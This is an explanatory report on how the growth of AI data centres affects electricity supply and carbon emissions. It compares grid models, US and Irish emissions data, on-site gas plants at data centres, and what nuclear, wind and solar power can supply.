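Carter, King and colleagues (2026), in *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy*, modelled how the US grid would respond if data centres grew faster than expected. They work for the Rhodium Group, a research firm that publishes a yearly forecast of US emissions. In the firm's baseline, data centres' electricity use nearly doubles between 2024 and 2030. In the faster-growth case, the annual growth rate is 30% higher until 2030 and 25% higher over the period to 2035. Data centres then use 14% of US generation in 2030 instead of 10%, and 18% in 2035 instead of 12%.

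They modelled both levels of demand under three sets of prices. In one, the cost of clean technology falls quickly and fossil fuels are relatively expensive. In another, the cost of clean technology falls slowly and fossil fuels are very cheap. The third lies between them.

Prices have little effect on which plants exist in 2030, because developers face long queues for grid connections and manufacturers have few gas turbines to sell. Companies therefore build almost the same plants whether demand is high or low. Most of these plants are clean, and at baseline demand they cover all the growth in electricity use and replace much of the retiring coal capacity. If data centres grow faster, existing coal and gas plants meet 55–85% of the extra demand by running for more hours.

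By 2035 companies have had time to build, and prices matter much more. If clean technology is cheap and fossil fuel is expensive, solar additions are more than double the baseline. If fossil fuel is very cheap, companies mostly build gas plants.

| Year | Baseline growth (million tonnes) | Faster data-centre growth (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,389 | – |
| 2030 | 1,104–1,164 | 1,235–1,274 |
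| 2035 | 1,024–1,160 | 1,085–1,308 |

In the table, faster growth raises total emissions from US power plants by 6–13% in 2035, but they are still 6–22% below their 2024 level. On these figures, AI slows decarbonisation but does not reverse it.

The extra emissions per kilowatt-hour of added demand also fall between 2030 and 2035. If the United States generates about 4,700 TWh in 2030 and 5,000 TWh in 2035 in the baseline, the extra data-centre demand is roughly 220 TWh in 2030 and 370 TWh in 2035. Dividing the added emissions by that demand gives about 500–600 g per kWh in 2030, which is close to a short-run marginal rate, and 170–400 g per kWh in 2035, which is close to a long-run rate.

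The model may overstate the increase if data-centre companies keep buying clean power as their demand grows. Carter and colleagues say that these purchases could offset part of the increase. They say that support for new nuclear, geothermal and carbon-capture projects could matter more, but that its effect is harder to quantify and will take longer to appear. However, the model assumes normal market conditions for developers, and disruption to trade and the Trump administration's attempts to slow wind and solar construction could make the response dirtier than projected.

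Faster growth also raises the cost of running the power system by 13–15% in 2035 and household electricity rates by about 2%. Data centres compete for transformers, turbines and other equipment, which makes clean projects for other customers more expensive. Higher household rates could also discourage people from replacing gas boilers and petrol cars with electric ones. The power-sector totals leave out the effect of this on emissions.

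### Models that compare AI with no growth at all

Wade and colleagues found a much larger effect in a model from the Open Energy Outlook, a project of Carnegie Mellon and North Carolina State universities. In the model, growth in data centres and cryptocurrency mining raises US power-sector emissions by about 30% in 2030, or 275 million tonnes a year, compared with no growth in their demand. More than 25 GW of old coal plants that would otherwise be on track to retire stay open, largely to serve data centres. DeCarolis (2025) explains in *Rising Demand, Rising Stakes for the Electricity Grid* that running these plants can cost less in the short run than building new gas, renewable or nuclear capacity.

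The effect of data centre demand on the grid varies by region. In the model, data centres in and around Virginia need another 100 TWh by 2030, and the region meets much of this by importing power from coal and gas plants elsewhere in the PJM grid. This keeps coal plants running and raises carbon intensity in western PJM from 420 to 480 g per kWh. Texas meets more of its new demand with wind power, because new transmission lines connect windy areas to the data centres.

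Clemmer, Chavez and colleagues (2026) also used a no-growth baseline in *Data Center Power Play*. They work for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that favours renewable energy. They used ReEDS, a government laboratory's model that calculates the cheapest mix of power plants for each region and year. In their central case, data-centre growth raises US power-sector emissions by 19% in 2035 under current policies. Gas and coal plants supply more than 60% of the extra electricity, and wind and solar farms supply nearly 40%, so *a* is about 0.4.

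| Study | Baseline for comparison | Year | Added emissions (million tonnes) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues | Slower data-centre growth | 2035 | 61–148 | 6–13% |
| Wade and colleagues | No growth in data centres or cryptocurrency mining | 2030 | 275 | 30% |
| Clemmer and colleagues, central case | No growth in data centres | 2035 | 229 | 19% |
| Clemmer and colleagues, high demand | No growth in data centres | 2035 | 342 | 29% |

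Carter and colleagues get the smallest increase mainly because their baseline already includes nearly a doubling of data-centre demand by 2030. Their 6–13% is the effect of only the growth beyond that, so the effect of all data-centre growth would be larger.

The percentage increase in emissions also depends on how clean the grid would otherwise have been. Wade and colleagues assumed that the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-power subsidies would continue, and their figures imply emissions of about 920 million tonnes in 2030 without the new demand. Clemmer and colleagues assumed that Congress's 2025 cuts to those subsidies would stand, and their equivalent figure is about 1,200 million tonnes in 2035. Adding 229 million tonnes to the cleaner grid would be a 25% increase instead of 19%. The two estimates are closer in tonnes than in percentages, and some of the remaining gap comes from cryptocurrency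 mining and from the earlier date of 2030, which gives companies less time to build.

Using a past year rather than a hypothetical future as the baseline can even change the apparent direction of the effect. In the central case of Clemmer and colleagues, power-sector emissions are 1% higher in 2035 than in 2026, but without data-centre growth they would have fallen by about 15%. It would be accurate to say that emissions barely changed while data centres expanded, or that the expansion cancelled nine years of progress, but only the comparison with no growth measures the effect of data centres.

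### How much policy changes the models' answer

Clemmer and colleagues also ran their model with the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits restored. Gas and coal still supply nearly half of the data centres' extra electricity until 2032, after which wind and solar meet almost all further growth. Total power-sector emissions fall by 33% between 2026 and 2035, even though data-centre demand more than doubles. The system costs 8% more up to 2035 but 4% less over the whole period to 2050. Emissions are still higher than they would be without the data centres, but the change in tax credits affects emissions more than the data centres do.

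The cheapest way to serve new demand without coal may still include gas. In *U.S. Data Center Emissions Through 2040*, Haley and Walter ran 100 scenarios for the consultancy Evolved Energy Research. Data-centre emissions rise by 50–110% over four years, and by 2040 they range from today's level to more than 2.5 times that. The 20 scenarios with the lowest emissions all phase out coal, partly by adding about 89 GW of gas plants. Avoiding that gas would take 194 GW of clean plants that can run at any hour and 935 GW of renewables by 2040. Haley and Walter multiply data centres' consumption by regional emission factors, so their totals measure data centres' share of emissions rather than the emissions they add.

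All these models probably miss part of the benefit from AI companies' spending. ReEDS builds whatever is cheapest, so it cannot represent a company that pays extra to restart a nuclear plant, and in the central case under current policies it adds no new nuclear capacity. But Clemmer and colleagues left out the turbine shortage, recent federal obstacles to wind and solar, and data centres' own gas plants. Omitting the obstacles to renewables makes the projected supply too clean, while omitting the turbine shortage could add too much new gas to it. The models are therefore more reliable for the near term, when few new plants of any kind can open, than for the 2030s.

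### What happened in the United States in 2025

US power plants generated a record amount of electricity in 2025, and their coal use rose. Their emissions rose by 4%, from 1,427 to 1,485 million tonnes, according to *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026) by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency.

| Source | Change in generation, 2024–2025 (TWh) | Change in emissions (million tonnes) |
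|---|---|---|
| Coal | +85 (+13%) | +78 |
| Gas | −64 (−4%) | −23 |
| Solar | +75 (+34%) | 0 |
| Wind | +12 (+3%) | 0 |
| Total | +119 (+3%) | +58 |

The EIA attributes the growth in generation to a hot summer, data centres and factories, but gives no separate figure for any of them. If US data centres used about 247 TWh in 2025, as Gröger and Behrens estimated, and their use grew by 17%, the world rate, they added very roughly 36 TWh. That is 30% of the increase in generation. Supplying this electricity would have emitted 13 million tonnes if it all came from gas plants and 33 million if it all came from coal plants, or 22–57% of the year's increase in emissions. The true share could be higher if data centres' use grew faster in the US than elsewhere.

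Demand growth doesn't explain why coal output rose while gas output fell. The clean-energy news site Canary Media reports that gas prices rose by 58% in 2025 as heating use and exports increased. Coal plants could then undercut some gas plants. At the emission rates implied by the EIA's figures, replacing 64 TWh of gas power with coal adds about 36 million tonnes of CO2, and the remaining 21 TWh of extra coal power adds about 19 million. Most of the increase in emissions therefore came from switching fuels, although higher demand left fewer idle gas plants available to replace coal and may have pushed up gas prices.

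Emissions would have risen much more without new solar farms. Solar and wind together added 87 TWh, almost three-quarters of the growth in generation. If they had grown as much while demand stayed flat, they could have displaced that much generation from coal or gas. Instead, the added output went to meeting new demand, as on the invented grid.

In *Data centers are slowing America’s shift away from coal*, an article for the climate news site Grist, Bittle reports that nearly every state outside the West generated more coal power in 2025 than in 2024. Utilities in Virginia almost doubled their coal power. Bittle attributes this to the state's data centres, but gas was expensive that year, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of fuel prices. The federal government ordered at least half a dozen coal plants to stay open, but those plants ran less than before, so the orders do not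 explain the increase.

### Ireland's wind farms and data centres

In Ireland, which has a small grid, data centres' share of metered electricity consumption rose from 5% in 2015 to 23% in 2025. According to the CSO, Ireland's statistics office, their annual use grew from 1,240 GWh to 7,663 GWh over that period, while all other customers' combined use grew by 8%.

Irish data centres' annual electricity consumption rose by 6.4 TWh between 2015 and 2025, while the country's wind output rose by about 5.2 TWh. Wind farms generated about 6.6 TWh in 2015, based on figures in Enerdata's *Renewables covered 25% of Ireland's power mix in 2015*, and 11.8 TWh in 2025, according to the CSO's *Electricity Supply by Source 2025* (2026).

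The most recent year looks slightly better because of solar power.

| Use or source | Change in Ireland, 2024–2025 (GWh) |
|---|---|
| Data centres' consumption | +690 |
| Other customers' consumption | +394 |
| Wind generation | +383 |
| Grid-scale solar generation | about +370 |
| Net imports | +1,069 |
| Coal generation | −493 |
| Gas generation | −118 |

New wind and solar power slightly exceeded the growth in data centres' consumption but not in total consumption. The Climate Change Advisory Council, which advises the Irish government, concludes in its *Annual Review 2026* (2026) that data-centre demand has matched or exceeded new renewable output in recent years. The renewable share of electricity demand has stayed near 41% since 2023, against a target of 50% for 2025.

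Emissions from Irish power stations still fell by about 9% in 2025, mainly because the country stopped burning coal in June and imported more electricity. Imports count as zero in Ireland's national emissions total, although power plants in Britain may burn gas to supply them. The carbon intensity of British electricity averaged 124 g per kWh in 2024, compared with 226 g in Ireland, so imports probably reduced emissions overall, but by less than the Irish figures suggest.

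Data centres also made it harder for Ireland to meet its legal limit on power-sector emissions. *National Energy Balance* (2026), from the state energy agency SEAI, provisionally estimates that the sector exceeded its 2021–2025 limit by 0.4 million tonnes. If data centres' annual electricity use had stayed at its 2021 level, they would have used about 10 TWh less over the following four years. At 226 g of emissions per kWh, that would have saved 2.3 million tonnes, nearly six times the excess. The saving could have been smaller if Ireland had cut its imports instead of its own gas generation.

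Supporters of data centres argue that the centres helped to pay for Ireland's wind farms. In *Data centres in the context of Ireland's carbon budgets*, a study for the campaign group Friends of the Earth, Daly (2024) replies that this would speed up decarbonisation only if renewable output grew faster than data centres' demand and by more than it would have without them. Between 2017 and 2023, data centres' electricity use grew by more than wind generation did. But data centres could have paid for all of the new wind power or none of it, because these figures don't show how many wind farms companies would have built if the data centres had gone elsewhere.

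Contracts give a better indication. In *Let's get real* (2025), an article for The Irish Times, Daly estimated that corporate purchase agreements for new wind power covered only 16% of the growth in data centres' demand between 2020 and 2023. Their demand rose by about 3,300 GWh, so the contracts covered roughly 530 GWh. Some of the buyers may not have been data-centre companies, and some wind farms might have opened even without a contract, so *a* was no higher than about 0.16 unless data centres also encouraged wind farms in other ways.

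Planning delays and grid limits held back Irish wind power more than a shortage of buyers did. At the end of 2025, 36 onshore projects with a combined capacity of 2.1 GW were waiting for planning decisions, and grid limits forced operators to waste about 10% of renewable output. Another customer for wind power would not speed up planning decisions or add grid capacity. In Texas, where developers can build more easily, the same customer might lead to much more clean generation. New Irish rules that require large data centres to match most of their demand with additional renewables may raise *a*, but only if developers can get those plants approved and connected.

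### When more clean power leads to more AI

Building more clean power for AI can increase fossil generation if it makes a larger AI project profitable. Gui and Dai (2026) examine this possibility in *Power Couple?*, using a model in which a government first decides how much renewable capacity to make available to an AI developer. The developer then chooses how capable to make its AI, from zero to the best that current methods allow. It can buy renewable power up to the available capacity and unlimited fossil power at a higher price.

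In the model, capability *x* requires energy in proportion to *x* raised to the power 1 + α, and customers will pay an amount proportional to *x* raised to the power λ. The key condition is whether

λ ≥ 1 + α.

If this holds, the value of AI grows at least as fast as the energy it needs, which Gui and Dai call "market-led scaling". If it does not hold, each improvement increases energy use proportionally more than value, which they call "resource-led scaling".

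Suppose that clean power costs $1 a unit, fossil power costs $3, and the most capable AI needs 100 units and sells for $180. Suppose also that halving the energy reduces the AI's value by 75%, to $45, in the market-led case and by 29%, to $127, in the resource-led case. The developer chooses the size that earns the most profit.

| Clean power available | Market-led: total use | Market-led: fossil use | Resource-led: total use | Resource-led: fossil use |
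|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 66 | 66 | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| 67 | 100 | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| 90 | 100 | 10 | 81 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 81 | 0 |

In the market-led case, a developer with 66 units of clean power earns about $12.40 by using only those units and $12 by adding 34 units of fossil power to build the most capable AI. With 67 units of clean power, the profits are $13.80 and $14, so the extra unit leads the developer to buy 33 units of fossil power. Each further unit of clean power replaces one unit of fossil power, but fossil use ends only when clean power can supply the entire project.

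The resource-led developer behaves differently because it gains little from the last improvements. They are never worth $3 a unit to it, so it stops buying fossil power once it has 9 units of clean power. More clean power then leads to more AI without more emissions.

In the market-led case, the outcome also depends on whether the government pays for the last units of clean capacity, which replace fossil power but no longer make AI more capable. The government builds them if they cost less than the combined value of the energy savings, the wider economic benefits of those savings, and the climate damage avoided. If the best sites are already in use and new power lines are expensive, it may stop before building them all.

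Gui and Dai add that AI may help people cope with climate change, for example through better storm forecasts. As the climate gets worse, the government has more reason to support the most capable AI, even if some of its power comes from fossil fuels. They call this the "adaptation trap". Under resource-led scaling, a worsening climate can instead lead the government to build enough clean capacity to supply all of AI's demand. Irregular wind and solar output weakens this result, because the developer may buy fossil power whenever clean power is unavailable.

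The model uses quantities estimated from data on the United States, China and the European Union. The US case is market-led, with λ at 3.46 and 1 + α at 2.47, and renewable contracts supply only 0.6% of AI's electricity. The China case is also market-led, but renewables supply about 72% of AI's electricity. In the EU case, which is resource-led, AI runs entirely on renewables but reaches only 59% of the maximum capability.

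These percentages are poor forecasts. Gui and Dai estimated λ from only three yearly observations per region, and other estimation methods reverse the classification of China and the EU, but not the United States. They estimated α by comparing data centres' total electricity use with AI test scores, but much of that electricity runs other software, and the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling quickly. The 0.6% figure for the United States is also hard to reconcile with the large volume of clean power technology companies have already bought.

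The main model also doesn't let the developer pay for new clean plants, which restricts one of the effects it is meant to examine. In the example, a developer with 67 units of clean power would pay up to $3 a unit for more instead of buying fossil power. If builders could supply it at that price, AI's demand would lead to new clean generation to meet it. The model fits places where permits, grid connections or equipment limit clean construction better than places where money is the main limit. The first group includes much of the United States until about 2030.

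Raising the price of fossil power can prevent the jump in fossil use. If fossil power costs $4 a unit in the example instead of $3, the market-led developer uses only clean power at every level of supply and expands as more becomes available. In Gui and Dai's US case, however, the price of fossil power would have to rise by 284% before the developer used only clean power at any level of supply. Alternatively, the cost of building clean capacity would have to fall by at least 77% for renewables to supply half of AI's electricity.

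## What changes when a data centre burns its own gas?

A data centre that burns its own gas usually emits more carbon per kilowatt-hour than the US grid average, and its emissions don't fall as the grid gets cleaner. On-site plants still supply only a small part of US data centres' electricity. But by October 2026 developers had announced more than 100 of them, totalling over 115 GW, more than twice California's peak demand, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026).

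### Why developers build their own plants

A developer who wants a grid connection applies to the local utility or regional grid operator. Planners then study which new lines and transformers the site would need, which then have to be built. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Cleanview, a firm that tracks US power projects, reports waits of up to seven years. Developers don't need approval from a utility or grid operator to build a plant that supplies only their own site, as Day and Chediak (2026) explain in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*.

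Opening a few years early is worth far more than the extra cost of on-site power. Cleanview estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10–12 billion per gigawatt, presumably per year. A site that constantly draws 1 GW uses 8.76 million MWh a year. Even if on-site power cost $50 more per MWh than grid power, the developer would pay about $440 million more a year.

Large gas turbines also have waiting lists, which some manufacturers put at five to seven years, so developers buy whatever they can get sooner. Cleanview found mobile generators on lorry trailers, turbines designed for aircraft and warships, refurbished industrial turbines, and piston engines like those in ships. One developer placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power plant. Elon Musk's xAI used mobile turbines to build its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in a few months.

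About three-quarters of the generating equipment that Cleanview could identify burned gas. Most of the developers' press releases mentioned renewables, but almost no developer planned to build them in the short term. *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a report by the energy research firm BloombergNEF, attributes this to the land that wind and solar farms need and the fact that they cannot generate on demand.

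### Turbines, engines and the grid

In a simple-cycle turbine, burning gas spins the blades and the hot exhaust escapes. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to boil water and drives a second turbine with the steam, so it gets more electricity from the same fuel. But it needs more equipment and takes longer to build. Piston engines fall between the two in efficiency.

The first three rows of the table use the fuel and emission rates adopted in *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Environmental Integrity Project, a US campaign group. The Texas rates are implied by Xie and colleagues' projections under current policies.

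| Supply | Share of fuel energy turned into electricity | Carbon intensity (g per kWh) | Emissions of a steady 100 MW site (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle turbine | 32% | 600 | 526,000 |
| Gas engine | 38% | 445 | 390,000 |
| Combined-cycle plant | 45% | 390 | 342,000 |
| Texas grid, 2024 | – | 335 | 293,000 |
| Texas grid, 2030 | – | 195 | 171,000 |

Few of the planned on-site plants will use combined-cycle turbines, so most will be near the top of the table. The figures for gas plants exclude methane leaks from wells and pipelines, which would raise their climate impact.

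On-site gas can be cleaner than grid power where the grid relies on coal. India's grid emits 695 g per kWh, more than even a simple-cycle gas turbine. In the United States, on-site gas may also emit less carbon than grid power if the grid would have met the extra demand with a coal plant that emits 900 g per kWh.

### Emissions from a single user

A private gas plant that serves only one data centre doesn't need the accounting conventions used to divide a shared grid's emissions, because all of its emissions result from that data centre's demand. Its average and short-run marginal emissions rates are also nearly the same, since no other plants respond when the data centre uses more power.

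The carbon footprint of such a site can therefore be calculated without grid data, but whether the site emits more than it would have on grid power still depends on the grid. In the table, a simple-cycle turbine in Texas emits 233,000 tonnes a year more than the 2024 grid would have for the same electricity. By 2030 the gap grows to 355,000 tonnes because the grid gets cleaner and the site doesn't change. The operator can reduce the site's emissions only by using less power, installing cleaner equipment or connecting to the grid.

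Even when the emissions can be traced, the company using the power may not report them. Amazon is building a data centre in Texas that will run on a gas plant developed by another company, Pacifico Energy. The San Antonio Current notes that Amazon may treat the plant as an unrelated business in its emissions reports.

An off-grid plant can also affect the grid's emissions through the price of gas. Matthias Fripp of the think tank Energy Innovation warns that demand from on-site plants could raise that price, according to Newsroom America. When gas prices rose in 2025, US utilities burned more coal.

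### What BloombergNEF's two figures measure

BloombergNEF estimates that on-site gas plants at US data centres would emit 345 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year if companies built every announced project. It puts the increase in emissions at 10% of what US power plants emitted in 2025, although 345 million tonnes is 23% of the 1,485 million tonnes those plants emitted.

The two figures answer different questions. The 345 million tonnes is everything the on-site plants would emit. Newsroom America gives the missing number: the plants would emit 152 million tonnes more in 2035 than if the data centres had drawn the same electricity from the grid. That difference is 10% of the 2025 total:

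345 million − 193 million from grid power = 152 million tonnes.

The result depends on which grid emission rate BloombergNEF used. If most of the plants are simple-cycle turbines emitting 600 g per kWh, 345 million tonnes corresponds to 575 TWh of electricity. Emitting 193 million tonnes to supply the same electricity from the grid implies a rate of about 336 g per kWh, close to the current US average.

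The comparison changes if grid power is counted at its marginal rate, meaning the emissions per kWh of added demand. The results of Carter and colleagues imply a marginal rate of 500–600 g per kWh in 2030, so on-site plants generating 575 TWh would emit at most 58 million tonnes more than grid supply. The implied rate for 2035 is 170–400 g, which raises the difference to 115–247 million tonnes. These figures are rough because Carter and colleagues modelled a smaller increase in demand, but they suggest that on-site gas would add far more carbon in 2035 than in 2030 if the plants are still running.

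Both calculations assume that the data centre would otherwise have run on grid power. If it would instead have spent those years waiting for a grid connection, all of its on-site emissions are additional, and the relevant figure is 345 million tonnes rather than 152 million.

### Why other totals are higher

The Environmental Integrity Project counted 74 gas plants planned for data centres, with a combined capacity of 143 GW. Bird and colleagues estimate that these plants could emit 662 million short tons (about 600 million tonnes) of greenhouse gases a year. That is nearly twice BloombergNEF's total, even though BloombergNEF's figure covers more capacity.

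| Estimate | US capacity (GW) | Assumed output, as a share of capacity | Emissions (million tonnes a year) | Emissions per GW (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and colleagues | 143 | Full output or the permit's maximum | 600 | 4.2 |
| Day and Chediak | 126 | 60% | 318 | 2.5 |
| BloombergNEF | 165 | 40–61% (implied) | 345 | 2.1 |

The 165 GW capacity figure comes from EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). The implied output is 40% of capacity if all the plants use simple-cycle turbines and 61% if all are combined-cycle.

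Bird and colleagues took emissions figures from permit documents where they could. US air permits state a plant's "potential to emit", which assumes that it runs as hard as the permit allows. For the 43 projects whose developers had not yet applied for a permit, the researchers assumed that the plants would run at full output all year. They also assumed simple-cycle turbines unless the developer had announced another type. Their total is therefore an upper limit and a poor forecast of actual emissions.

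Actual output will be lower, partly because servers rarely draw their full load. An off-grid site also needs spare machines because it can't draw on the grid when one fails. In July 2026 a fault stopped the turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia for 24 hours, and the site had to run on diesel generators, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). Where developers disclose a plant's "firm output", the power it can reliably deliver, Cleanview's database now lists it separately from total capacity, according to Thomas's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026).

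### Amazon's plant in Texas

GW Ranch, the gas plant for Amazon's data centre in Pecos County, Texas, shows how much a plant's permitted emissions can differ from its likely emissions. It would have 35 turbines and a capacity of 7.65 GW, more than any gas plant now operating in the United States, according to CTV News. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the company's involvement in August 2026 (Webb, 2026, *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*).

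Potential emissions in the permit documents are 33.2 million short tons (30 million tonnes) a year. This is about 2% of emissions from US power plants in 2025, and nearly twice what Xie and colleagues project for all AI sites in Texas in 2030.

The plant's turbines will be much less efficient than those in ordinary gas power stations, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Real Reason Data Center Gas Power Plants Are So Dirty*. At 600 g per kWh, the plant would emit 30 million tonnes a year if it generated about 50 TWh, or 75% of what its turbines could produce. If it ran at 40–60% of capacity, it would emit 16–24 million tonnes. Day and Chediak report that Amazon is also considering solar panels and batteries at the site, which could reduce the plant's output further.

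### How many plants will companies build?

Construction has not begun on most of the announced capacity. Of more than 115 GW in Cleanview's October count, 4.9 GW was operating and 15.8 GW was under construction. This 20.7 GW would emit about 43–52 million tonnes a year, or 3–3.5% of US power-sector emissions in 2025, at the rates per gigawatt in the last two estimates above.

Even 20.7 GW, running at 40% of capacity, would generate about 73 TWh a year, twice the on-site generation that Xie and colleagues recently projected for US AI sites in 2030. Construction is also speeding up. Thomas reports that operating capacity nearly doubled and capacity under construction roughly quadrupled between June and October 2026.

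Some doubt that developers can keep this up. The energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that much of the forecast off-grid capacity won't materialise, and Canary Media's *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won't fix the problem* describes shortages of turbines and of workers to maintain them. Local opposition and permits are also obstacles. New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for a 2.5 GW Oracle campus in July. More than a third of the projects BloombergNEF tracked in August were in Texas, where the governor had just announced a pause in data-centre approvals.

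SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm, expects on-site power to supply well over half of new US data-centre capacity. It argues that new suppliers of engines and fuel cells have made the turbine shortage easier to overcome than many feared. Cleanview found specific equipment deals at about two-thirds of the 46 projects in its earlier study. An equipment order is better evidence than a press release, but a developer can still resell the machines or move them to another site. The plants already running or under construction are the most reliable basis for an estimate, and it would take several times as many to emit 345 million tonnes a year.

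### A bridge to the grid or a permanent supply?

Many developers describe on-site gas as a bridge until a grid connection is ready. A 100 MW data centre that runs on simple-cycle turbines for five years, then on grid power at 195 g per kWh for 20 years, emits about 6 million tonnes. If it keeps using the turbines for all 25 years, it emits about 13 million. Whether it switches to the grid therefore affects total emissions more than the first five years of turbine use do.

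Cost and reliability both favour using on-site gas as a bridge to a grid connection. According to Le Fil IA's *Les centres de données se dotent de leurs propres centrales au gaz* (2026), Brendan Pierpont of Energy Innovation calls it a very expensive way to cover a gap of five to seven years, after which the plant would serve as backup. xAI's Colossus 1 started off-grid and now has a grid connection, which shows that a company will connect when it can, but not how much it then uses its turbines. xAI has since turned to gas turbines again for a second site, Colossus 2, and Musk bought a mobile-turbine company in July 2026.

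Building an on-site gas plant may lock a data centre into using gas, because even a plant that was expensive to build can be cheap to run. Once the developer has paid for the turbines, only fuel and maintenance count in the choice between on-site and grid power. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, a simple-cycle turbine burns about $43 of fuel per MWh, so its owner saves money by running it whenever grid power costs more than that plus maintenance. BloombergNEF warns that developers may therefore keep running plants they intended to be temporary.

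The owner of an efficient combined-cycle plant has more reason to keep it running, because it would burn only about $30 of fuel per MWh at the same gas price. Supplying the 100 MW site for 25 years, the plant would emit about 8.5 million tonnes, compared with 6 million from a dirtier turbine that the owner stops using after five years. Installing cleaner gas equipment can therefore raise lifetime emissions if it delays the move to the grid.

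Some plants may also keep running by selling power to other customers. A 9.2 GW plant planned in Ohio would supply both a data centre and the grid, according to CTV News. Its emissions would be partly offset if it displaced coal power, but not if it displaced new wind or solar farms.

Whether these plants will be temporary is still disputed, and there is little direct evidence because developers announced most of the projects after the start of 2025 and few sites have yet received a grid connection. The type of plant gives some indication. A developer can return or sell mobile turbines, but a multi-gigawatt plant beside a remote gas field has few other uses unless someone builds power lines to it. Small, inefficient machines at sites with a confirmed connection date are therefore the most plausible candidates for temporary use, and large purpose-built plants such as GW Ranch are the most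 likely to run for decades.

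## What can nuclear, wind and solar power supply to AI, and how soon?

Until about 2030, most new clean power for AI will have to come from solar farms, wind farms and batteries, because developers can build them sooner than reactors. Restarted and upgraded reactors will add a few gigawatts. New reactors could supply much more in the 2030s, but only if companies can build them for far less than the last American ones cost.

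### What one gigawatt of constant demand requires

A group of data centres that draws a constant 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year. The number of power plants needed to generate that much depends on their capacity factor, which is a plant's actual output over a year divided by what it would generate at full power all year:

capacity needed = average demand ÷ capacity factor.

| Source | Typical US capacity factor | Capacity that generates 8.76 TWh a year (GW) |
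|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 90% | 1.1 |
| Onshore wind | 35% | 2.9 |
| Solar | 25% | 4.0 |

The largest solar farm due to open in the United States in 2026 is the 837 MW Tehuacana Creek 1 in Texas, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Almost five farms of that size would be needed to generate 8.76 TWh a year, and together they would cover roughly 100 square kilometres. The 3.65 GW SunZia wind project in New Mexico could generate about 11 TWh a year by itself.

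Solar farms can generate as much electricity in a year as the data centres use without meeting their demand in every hour. On an average day, 4 GW of solar panels generate 24 GWh, which equals the data centres' daily use. If the panels generate 3 GW for eight hours, the data centres use 8 GWh directly and need 16 GWh from batteries for the other 16 hours. Batteries lose about 15% of the energy they store, so the solar farms need about 4.5 GW of panels to make up the loss.

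Three 1 GW groups of data centres running on solar power would need all the batteries added in the US in 2025 to get through an average night. The American Clean Power Association, a trade group, counted a record 46.5 GWh of new US batteries that year, according to Particle News' *US clean power hit 50 GW record in 2025 as storage boomed*.

Solar power is harder to rely on in winter. If the capacity factor falls to 15% in December, the data centres need about 7.5 GW of panels, and the output of many of those panels would go unused in June. Getting through a week of very dark weather would take up to 168 GWh of stored energy, more than ten times the amount needed overnight. Adding wind farms reduces the need for storage, because in much of the United States the wind blows harder at night and in winter. For the remaining calm, dark days, the data centres need backup from hydro reservoirs, gas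 plants or batteries that can run for days. Long power lines also help by connecting the data centres to places with different weather.

Nuclear power needs backup too. A reactor shuts down for about a month every 18 to 24 months to refuel, and sometimes stops without warning. Data centres that depend on a single reactor would then lose their whole supply, so they need a grid connection or a second source of the same size.

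### Buying power from reactors that already run

According to Deloitte's *Renewable energy industry outlook*, nuclear plants account for 22% of the carbon-free power that the largest cloud companies have contracted for, and renewables for the rest. Technology companies have contracts with reactors that are running, closed or not yet built, and how much clean power a contract adds depends on which kind it covers.

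Amazon has agreed to buy up to 1.92 GW from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which opened in the 1980s. The contract changes who receives the power but adds almost no new generation. For every gigawatt of constant supply that moves to a data centre, other customers need 8.76 TWh a year from other sources. If gas plants emitting 400 g of CO2 per kWh provide it, emissions rise by 3.5 million tonnes a year.

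A contract can still preserve clean power by keeping a reactor open. Meta signed a 20-year agreement in 2025 for the output of the Clinton plant in Illinois, starting when a state subsidy ends in 2027. The plant's previous owner had planned to close it in 2017, before the state introduced that subsidy. Closure looks less likely now that electricity prices are higher and federal tax credits support existing reactors, so counting all of Clinton's output as additional would overstate the contract's effect.

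### Restarting closed reactors

Restarting closed reactors adds more clean power because they generate nothing today. The Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) calls the attempt to restart three American plants unprecedented. Together they have a capacity of 2.25 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers*.

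| Plant | Capacity (MW) | Main buyers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 800 | Rural electricity cooperatives | Fuel loaded, not yet running |
| Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 | Microsoft | Environmental review complete, restart due in 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 | Google | Restart planned for 2029 |

Palisades is the closest to running. Its owner, Holtec, began loading fuel at the end of August but paused in September after a fuel assembly tilted. By 30 November it had finished loading and put the reactor's lid back on (World Nuclear News, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*, 2026). The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, had predicted a restart before the end of the year (Combs, *Palisades power plant will restart before end of year, Chris Wright says*, 2026), but Holtec would not name a date (EconoTimes, *Holtec Gives No Palisades Restart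 Date Despite Wright’s Forecast*, 2026). Opponents of the restart cite a series of recent incidents at the plant.

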